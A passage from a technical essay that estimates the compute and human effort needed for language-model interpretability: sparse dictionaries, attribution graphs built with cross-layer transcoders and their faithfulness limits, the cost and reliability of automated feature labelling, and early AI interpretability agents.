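The first term is the router's compute and the second is the chosen expert's. Their sum is smallest when $N = \sqrt{2n}$, which makes compute per token grow as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of features, total compute would grow as $n^{1.5}$ instead of $n^2$. For 131 million features, the best design has about 16,000 experts with 8,000 features each, and training dictionaries for all 32 layers would take under 5% of the compute used for pretraining.

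Running the model and storing its activations would be manageable at that size. Running Llama-3.1 8B on 1.28 trillion tokens takes about 3% of its pretraining compute. Storing the activations from every layer would take about 340 petabytes. Using each activation eight times would reduce that to about 42 petabytes, less than the 110 petabytes Google stored for Gemma Scope 2. But Mudide and colleagues tested at most 128 experts, and duplicate features were already reducing the quality of the dictionaries. With 16,000 experts, a common feature might need thousands of copies.

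## What does an attribution graph cost, and how much of a model's behaviour does it explain?

A dictionary shows which features are active on a prompt, but not how the model used them to reach its answer. An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt influenced each other and the output. Anthropic published the most widely used method in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried.

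### From a prompt to a graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate all the model's MLPs at once. If $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and $a^l$ is the list of feature strengths, then

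$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{m \le l} V^{m \to l} a^m$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ is the reconstructed MLP output. The sum lets a feature write to its own layer and every later one. This helps because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row, and ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, need a new copy of the feature at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer.

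Next, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with the CLT. Errors in this replacement model build up from layer to layer, so for the prompt under study the researchers add back the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from earlier ones, and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly on this prompt, but only because of the corrections.

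With all this frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a simple product of the source's strength and a fixed weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "Texas" feature, the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If other features contribute 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the Texas feature receives 3.5 in total. One backward pass through the model (the procedure used to calculate gradients during training) computes all the edges into one target.

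The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a Texas feature supplies half the input of a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 40% of the output's input. If the Texas feature also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence on the output is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. By default, the researchers keep just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves 1 in 10 nodes and 1 in 500 edges.

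A person then groups features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. For the Dallas prompt, the grouped graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

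The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the real one. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Such tests are partly circular. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature will almost certainly produce the direct effects shown in the graph, because the edges were computed from the same weights. Checking for the predicted effects further along the path is more informative.

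### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token reproduces their figures well. Each feature has one encoder vector and, on average, a decoder vector for about half the layers. With $F$ features in total across $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and $T$ training tokens, the compute is about

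$$6 \times F \times d \times \left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right) \times T$$

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 26 and 2,304 | 42 and 3,584 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| FLOPs from the formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| Published estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100 hours at 50% efficiency | 210 | 3,844 |
| Share of pretraining compute | about 1.2% | about 1.6% |

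Google pretrained the smaller model on about 2 trillion tokens and the larger on 8 trillion, and the last row uses these figures. The share is small and nearly the same for both models, but these are example settings, and there is no evidence that 5 million features cover the 9B model as well as 2 million cover the 2B model.

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku was much larger, with 30 million features, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Haiku's dimensions. If they matched those of Gemma 2 9B, training the CLT would have taken 32 times the compute in the table's last column, or about 120,000 H100 hours. That is about half the compute Google used to pretrain Gemma 2 9B.

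The deeper the model, the more compute a CLT takes relative to ordinary transcoders. With the same number of features per layer, it takes 11 times as much for a 42-layer model and about 16 times as much for a 61-layer model. Even if dictionaries grew only in proportion to the model's width, and their training text in proportion to the model's training text, a CLT's share of the compute budget would rise with the number of layers.

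A CLT needs far fewer features in total for the same quality, which partly offsets the compute its extra decoders require. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others. They expect that code that skips inactive features could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. This would remove most of the extra arithmetic that comes with depth, but they had not written such code.

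Outside Anthropic, training a CLT has taken more GPU time than the formula suggests. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released open-source code and used it to train a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B. Training on only 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The formula gives about 19 GPU-hours at the 50% efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assumed. Storage was also a problem because a CLT needs activations from every layer, though compression reduced them from about 20 terabytes to 4.

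### Tracing one prompt

Once trained, the same CLT works for any number of prompts, but each prompt needs its own graph. In the 18-layer model, about 100 features are active per token, so a 20-token prompt gives about 2,000 feature nodes and up to 2 million edges between them. A 1,000-token prompt gives about 100,000 nodes and up to 5 billion edges, which would take up 20 gigabytes at four bytes each.

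A longer prompt has more active features and so needs more backward passes, and each pass also takes longer. Compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. For a model with 9 billion parameters, a backward pass takes at most about 18 billion FLOPs per token. A full graph would then take a second or two on an H100 for the 20-token prompt and about an hour for the 1,000-token prompt. Even the longer graph takes little compute compared with training the CLT. But a graph explains only one output token, so a full account of a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs.

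For long prompts, researchers build only part of the graph. They start at the output, find the most influential features, trace those back, and stop at a fixed number of nodes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set the limit at 7,500 feature nodes. With per-layer transcoders, each graph took seconds for Qwen3-0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen3-14B. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used a limit of 8,192 nodes on Gemma 2 2B and skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph.

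Limiting the number of nodes keeps the graph manageable, but leaves out more features as the prompt gets longer. At 100 features per token, 7,500 nodes would cover every active feature on a 75-token prompt, but only 7.5% of them on a 1,000-token prompt. That may be enough if a few features account for most of the model's output. The omissions are more worrying for an AI agent, whose decisions may depend on details scattered over tens of thousands of tokens.

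Tracing can also take little enough compute to run on whole datasets. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine GPU-seconds per prompt. They used the model's own neurons, so they didn't need to train a dictionary. They also automated the grouping step by clustering neurons that respond to the same input tokens and promote the same outputs. They ran the method on Qwen3-32B too, which is larger than any model in Hanna and Ameisen's study.

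### How much a graph captures

The hardest test of a CLT is to run the replacement model without corrections. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small.

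For individual graphs, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output. These are the scores for one prompt, a line from a patent document that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

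| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ greatly, probably because the unexplained share of the input compounds at each step of a path. If 80% of the input at each step comes from known sources, a path of $k$ steps is fully accounted for only $0.8^k$ of the time. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Combined with the completeness scores above, those lengths predict replacement scores of 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37. The match may be partly luck, since the lengths come from a different prompt, but it shows how much of a CLT's advantage could come from shorter paths.

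Averages over a larger set of prompts also favoured cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change, while adding features helped less and less.

Pruning then gives up some of what the graph captured. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt about a made-up acronym, at four different thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
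|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 adds 0.17 to completeness, but someone has to interpret 181 more nodes.

The graphs predict what happens inside the real model reasonably well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much downstream features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph.

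The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku performed worse than the largest one for the 18-layer model, even though it had three times as many features and was trained on about five times as much text. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5%, and it had 235 features active per token instead of 88. At those rates, a 20-token prompt has about 11 million possible edges instead of 2 million. The comparison is imperfect because the Haiku CLT was also trained on chat data and used different sparsity settings, but it fits the earlier evidence that larger models need more features to reach the same error.

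The success rate of about a quarter is the researchers' informal estimate for this CLT, and "satisfying insight" is a subjective standard. They say that even on the successful prompts, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. They found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the others or the CLT had missed the features.

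Hanna and Ameisen's study shows that a successful explanation may cover little of the computation behind an output. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. In the 14B model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching such features off made the model worse at choosing "an". Yet only a small proportion of the total influence on the output passed through them, probably because most of the computation went into recognising that some article was needed.

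A low success rate also limits what researchers can conclude when tracing finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and tracing would reveal such a mechanism 25% of the time. If tracing finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that a clean result from their method would be very modest evidence of safety.

### When attention does the important work

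Freezing attention makes the edges easy to compute, but the graph then leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The attribution graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show how the model selected that token.

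An attribution graph can miss a decisive step when that step depends on attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers suspect that attention is decisive on many prompts, and say that their graphs can be essentially useless in such cases.

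Explaining an attention pattern takes more work than explaining an MLP feature because attention depends on pairs of features. The attention from one token position to another depends on how well the first position's query matches the second's key. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of features to consider for every pair of positions, and each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) matches them differently.

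Several groups have started to account for attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to attribution graphs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained replacements for attention layers as well as MLPs, and anyone can now use them to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia's website. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces attention from a single forward pass, without training a replacement.

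A CLT can therefore be extended to attention, but this adds either more dictionaries or more edges. It is also not yet standard practice. Draye and colleagues' library still freezes attention, and they list including it as future work.

### Errors and silent features

The method can fail on unusual prompts even when attention is not the problem. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The CLT's training data presumably contained little text like it. A safety team would want to understand disguised requests, so average scores on ordinary text probably overstate how useful the graphs would be to that team.

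The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's output can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model makes up an answer about a partly familiar name, explaining the error requires explaining why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works if the analyst already suspects what is missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to search through.

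### Do larger dictionaries give more faithful graphs?

A CLT can produce the right outputs by different steps from the original model. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the 18-layer model and to its corrected replacement, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The effects then differed more with each layer, especially in size.

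Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and matched more of the model's outputs, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Their features were also narrower. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and each feature covered fewer of the prompts as the CLT got larger. Adding features can therefore reduce the number of error nodes while making the remaining graph less faithful and its features harder to group.

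*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) traces one kind of unfaithfulness to the way CLTs are trained. It uses a toy network whose workings are known exactly. The network takes four inputs and outputs yes if the first two differ and the last two differ. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced the output perfectly with no active features at the second layer. Its first-layer features mapped the inputs directly to the final answer and wrote it to the second layer's output, so the graph showed one step instead of the network's actual two.

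The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. A feature that writes to one layer with strength 1 has a combined length of 1. If it also writes to a second layer with strength 1, the length rises only to √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 2. The CLT therefore reduces its penalty whenever an early feature can replace a later one.

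It is harder to tell how often this happens in real language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. The paper offers preliminary evidence from cases where CLTs and per-layer transcoders gave very different explanations of the same behaviour. In one case, Gemma 2 2B completed a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders suggested that general features for verbs in a list worked together with features for words about selling, while the CLT suggested that the model had memorised the text. Changing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, so they do affect its output, but the CLT had no counterpart to them.

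Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this problem in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph showed none of this. Merging makes CLT graphs short enough to read, but it can also remove steps that the model takes.

One safeguard is to trace important prompts with both a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders. With equal numbers of features, training per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B would add only about 9% to the compute for its CLT. The larger burden would fall on analysts, who would have to read a second, longer graph for every prompt. An experienced analyst already needs an hour or two for the first.

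## How much human work does labelling take, and can stronger models do it?

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which covers one place in one layer, has about 12 million alive features. A person who spent one minute describing each would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

One minute per feature is an optimistic estimate. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues had an expert describe 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the texts that activated them most. This took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, because the expert wrote roughly three descriptions for each neuron and tested and revised them. At that speed, 12 million features would take 360 years of full-time work.

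Interpreting attribution graphs also takes human time. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it takes a few hours to understand the circuits found on a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per graph and one graph per token, fully explaining a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

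### From activating text to a score

Automated interpretability gives the labelling to a language model. The open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* works like this:

1. Run the target model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show the explainer model 40 short passages on which a feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a brief description of what they have in common.
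3. Give only the description to a scorer, which can be the same language model, and ask it to predict where the feature fires in other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The last two steps matter because explainer models nearly always produce a plausible description. If the description also predicts activations on new text, there is at least some evidence that it is correct.

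Take a neuron that Leo Gao found during OpenAI's first study of this kind. It fires on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation covered every use of "stop". The simulation score is the correlation between the strengths that the scorer predicts and the real ones. With made-up numbers for one sentence, the result might be:

| | I | can't | stop | at | this | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
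| Real strength | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted strength | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.63. Without the second "stop", it would be a perfect 1.

The detection score is simpler. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it as the share of passages that the scorer classifies correctly. A typical test, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), has ten active passages and ten silent ones, so guessing gives about 0.5.

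The description "the word 'stop'" correctly predicts all ten active passages. If the silent passages are random text, they probably don't contain the word, so the description is right about those too and scores 20/20. If the silent passages are about bus stops and stop signs, the same description of the same neuron is wrong about all ten and scores 10/20, no better than guessing.

### GPT-4 labels GPT-2

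In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4 to simulate the neurons from the descriptions.

Most of the descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. About 5,200, or 1.7%, scored at least 0.7, according to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*.

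Much of the reason for the low scores seems to be that neurons are hard to explain. The team also searched for directions that were easier to explain. GPT-4 described a random direction, the researchers adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and GPT-4 described it again. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the resulting directions at layer 10 scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. Part of this gain was guaranteed because the procedure optimised the score itself, but GPT-4 could clearly do better when it had something simpler to describe.

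The study also varied the size of each model. Stronger explainers wrote better descriptions, but the improvement was slow and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Making the target model larger lowered scores by much more than stronger explainers raised them. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the target grows, and OpenAI suspected that later layers were harder to explain. If the same were true of dictionary features, the difficulty of explaining them would grow faster than explainers improve.

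Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored SAE features in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that scores rose with model size. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so the larger models also had larger dictionaries. They suspect that features in larger dictionaries are more specific, which makes the text that activates them easier to tell apart from other text. That would be encouraging for the amount of work labelling takes, but it would also make it easier for a sloppy description to pass the test.

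### What the labels cost

By 2024 the price of describing a feature had fallen to almost nothing. The table shows the cost for 12 million features at published prices. The first seven rows use figures from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, with 100 test passages per feature for scoring. The last row uses Choi and colleagues' costs.

| Task | Published price | Cost for 12 million features |
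|---|---|---|
| Describing, with Llama 3.1 70B | $200 per million | $2,400 |
| Scoring by text similarity | $50 per 100,000 | $6,000 |
| Detection, with Llama 3.1 70B | $588 per 100,000 | $71,000 |
| Fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B | $676 per 100,000 | $81,000 |
| Simulation in one pass, with Llama 3.1 70B | $3,600 per 100,000 | $430,000 |
| Detection, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5,500 per 100,000 | $660,000 |
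| Simulation token by token, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $219,100 per 100,000 | $26 million |
| Writing 25 descriptions and keeping the best | 2.3 cents each | $280,000 |

The $200 figure looks too low. Each feature has forty passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens in total, and just reading them would cost about $440 per million features at the price per token implied by the scoring costs. But even several times $2,400 would be much less than the cost of checking the descriptions.

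Describing every feature in the dictionary and running both cheap tests would cost roughly $155,000. Training a dictionary of 13 million features for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B would take about 45,000 H100 hours, or $90,000 at $2 an hour, assuming as before that training text grows with dictionary size. The two costs are therefore similar at this size. For a dictionary ten times larger, labelling would cost ten times as much and training a hundred times as much, so labelling should become a smaller share of the total as dictionaries grow.

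Rare features need more text before anyone can describe them. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on the pipeline's 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%, so most of these features were not dead. Collecting 40 examples of a feature that fires once per billion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens. Processing that much text takes a lot of compute, but only once, because researchers can collect examples for every feature in the same pass.

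### Do stronger explainers write better labels?

Choi and colleagues sampled 25 descriptions for each direction of each neuron from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters simulated the neuron from each description, and they kept the highest-scoring one. The average score rose with the number of descriptions sampled, quickly at first and then more slowly. Labelling all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

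After fine-tuning on the winning descriptions, GPT-4o-mini did as well with 50 attempts as it did with 150 without fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer, trained on the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's best descriptions, did slightly better still. This explainer was the same size as the target model, so labelling doesn't require an explainer larger than the target.

The automated descriptions also scored higher than the expert's on the 100 neurons mentioned earlier, averaging 0.61 against 0.55. The comparison was fairly favourable to the automated method, which had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert had three. The scorer had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, so it might have given their style higher scores. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the scorer, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, at 0.38 against 0.34.

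*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared explainers on SAE features. These are median scores, and the human descriptions cover 100 features:

| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
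| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote better labels than the 8-billion-parameter one, but Claude did no better than the larger Llama, perhaps because the researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama. People did better than the models only on simulation.

The two best models and people all scored about 0.75, which suggests that something other than the explainer's ability limited the scores. Some features may have no short description. Others depend on text further back than the 32 tokens the explainer was given, and the researchers left these for later work because longer passages would require fewer examples or a more expensive explainer. All these explainers date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. They might find patterns that the older models and people missed, but they should help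 most with features that depend on earlier text, since they can process much longer passages.

### Labels that are too broad

The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall, because it covers all of the feature's activations, but poor precision, because the feature doesn't fire on much of the text that matches the label. An analyst who read this label on an attribution graph would miss that the model was responding to a refusal to stop.

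A test can easily miss low precision if it includes few silent passages, meaning passages where the feature doesn't fire. Suppose a feature fires in one passage per million, and its description wrongly matches one passage in 10,000. The description would match about 100 silent passages for every passage where the feature fires, so its precision would be about 1%. A test with 100 random silent passages would still find no mistakes 99% of the time.

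Finding about ten of those mistakes would take 100,000 passages where the feature is inactive. That would cost nearly $6 per feature at the Llama price for detection, or $70 million for 12 million features. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because features become rarer and more specific while random passages stay just as easy to rule out.

Drawing examples from a feature's whole range of activations, rather than only the strongest, can improve or worsen its description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives an example of each. For one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer when given only the strongest examples. Given examples from the whole range, it added "buff" and "Buffy" (a television heroine), and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples were clearly about food and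 leftovers, and the resulting description scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

A feature that responds to two unrelated things is hard to explain, because a short description that covers both has to be vague. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes this problem to requiring a single description, and instead uses several cooperating AI agents to explain such neurons.

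*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to GPT-4's descriptions from the OpenAI study, checking whether each neuron fired on all text about the stated concept and on no other text. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. The paper also found little evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour in the way their descriptions implied.

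### Readable features in random networks

A precise label can give very little information about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and ran the usual labelling pipeline. These randomized networks had learned nothing about language, so one might expect their features to be unreadable.

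For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were further apart for small models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's usual vector in the trained model with random noise, using fresh noise each time the token appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, so they do depend on whether there is a consistent pattern to describe.

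The likely explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word appears rarely, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on one word, and a label naming that word will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, whereas in random networks features mostly kept firing on one or a few tokens.

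The labels accurately described features that did not come from training, so a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model reasons with.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE's training instead. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version, fixed the encoder in another, and let the decoder's directions move only a little from their random starting points in a third. On real activations, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

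In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, an SAE with entirely random weights scored only about 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. These tests can therefore reject a dictionary that has learned nothing, but they are bad at telling a partly random one from a good one. Most studies that report a dictionary's average score would be more convincing if they also reported a random baseline's score.

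### Harder tests

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a cheaper way to test precision, using passages that resemble the active ones but on which the feature does not fire. Researchers could take them from text on which a similar feature fires. For the eleven San Francisco features in Anthropic's largest dictionary, for example, the scorer would have to tell apart passages that all mention the city, so "San Francisco" would not be an adequate label for any of them. The paper cites earlier work in which many existing descriptions could not separate similar features. Each passage costs no more to score than a random one, so the test avoids the $70 million bill, but it can miss mistakes on text that no similar feature covers.

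Comparing two scores can also expose mistakes. One Gemma feature's description, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but the description was too vague about context for it to identify which passages would contain them. Human ratings agreed best with fuzzing, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scoring methods based on text similarity and on how well a description predicts the text had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.34, so they are better suited to a first sorting.

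Some features are easier to understand from their effect on the output. The same paper describes a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but fires on text with no obvious common theme. Its ordinary description got a detection score of only 0.6. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, has also tried showing the explainer which next tokens a feature promotes. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a similar method, now available on the platform, that gives shorter labels to features on attribution graphs.

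Intervention scoring tests such labels directly. The researchers strengthen a feature, let the target model continue some text, and measure how much easier this makes it for another model to guess the feature's description from the continuation. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to score slightly better on this test, so some features that look unreadable may only need a different kind of label. Trained SAEs also scored clearly higher than random ones.

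With this test, the compute needed for labelling depends on the size of the target model. The less compute-intensive tests largely avoid this. With 30 prompts of up to 64 tokens, each continued by up to eight tokens with and without the change, scoring 12 million features would require the target model to process up to 50 billion tokens. Finding the right strength for each change takes further runs. That is practical for a small model, but for a large one it would make sense to test only the features that matter to a particular question.

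### The work that remains for people

Writing labels is no longer the bottleneck, because a model can do the 100 years of work described at the start of this section. It can describe 12 million features for a few thousand dollars and score them for a few hundred thousand dollars. On the standard tests, its descriptions are about as good as a person's.

People can also check average quality without reading the whole dictionary. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels is enough to estimate the share of bad ones to within about 5 percentage points, whatever the dictionary's size, and takes 24 hours at 3.6 minutes per label. However, this reveals little about whether any particular feature's label is right, and some errors matter more than others. Someone who searches the labels for signs of deception will miss a relevant feature if its label is wrong, even if 95% of the others are right.

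Analysts therefore still have to check each label they rely on. Checking the 55 features on a typical pruned graph at the same speed would take more than three hours, and working out how they fit together takes longer. This work grows with the number of behaviours people want explained. Cheaper labels reduce it only a little, so the amount of human work will stay high unless AI agents that design and run their own experiments can also check the labels and read the graphs.

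## Can AI agents carry out the whole analysis?

Researchers are trying to get AI agents to do the rest of the analysis, from choosing experiments to judging explanations. These agents are language models that use tools, read the results and decide what to do next.

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It explains the parts of a circuit, a set of attention heads and MLPs that together perform one task. The agent can check the model's next-word prediction at an intermediate layer, see where an attention head attends, and replace a component's output with its output on another prompt. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It stops when it gives a final description without requesting another test.

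One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To test whether a head dealt only with giving, the agent wrote a new prompt in which Sarah and Michael go to the park and Sarah talks to someone. It also tried a prompt in which a company sends a proposal to a client, to test whether the head depended on people's names. The agent used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

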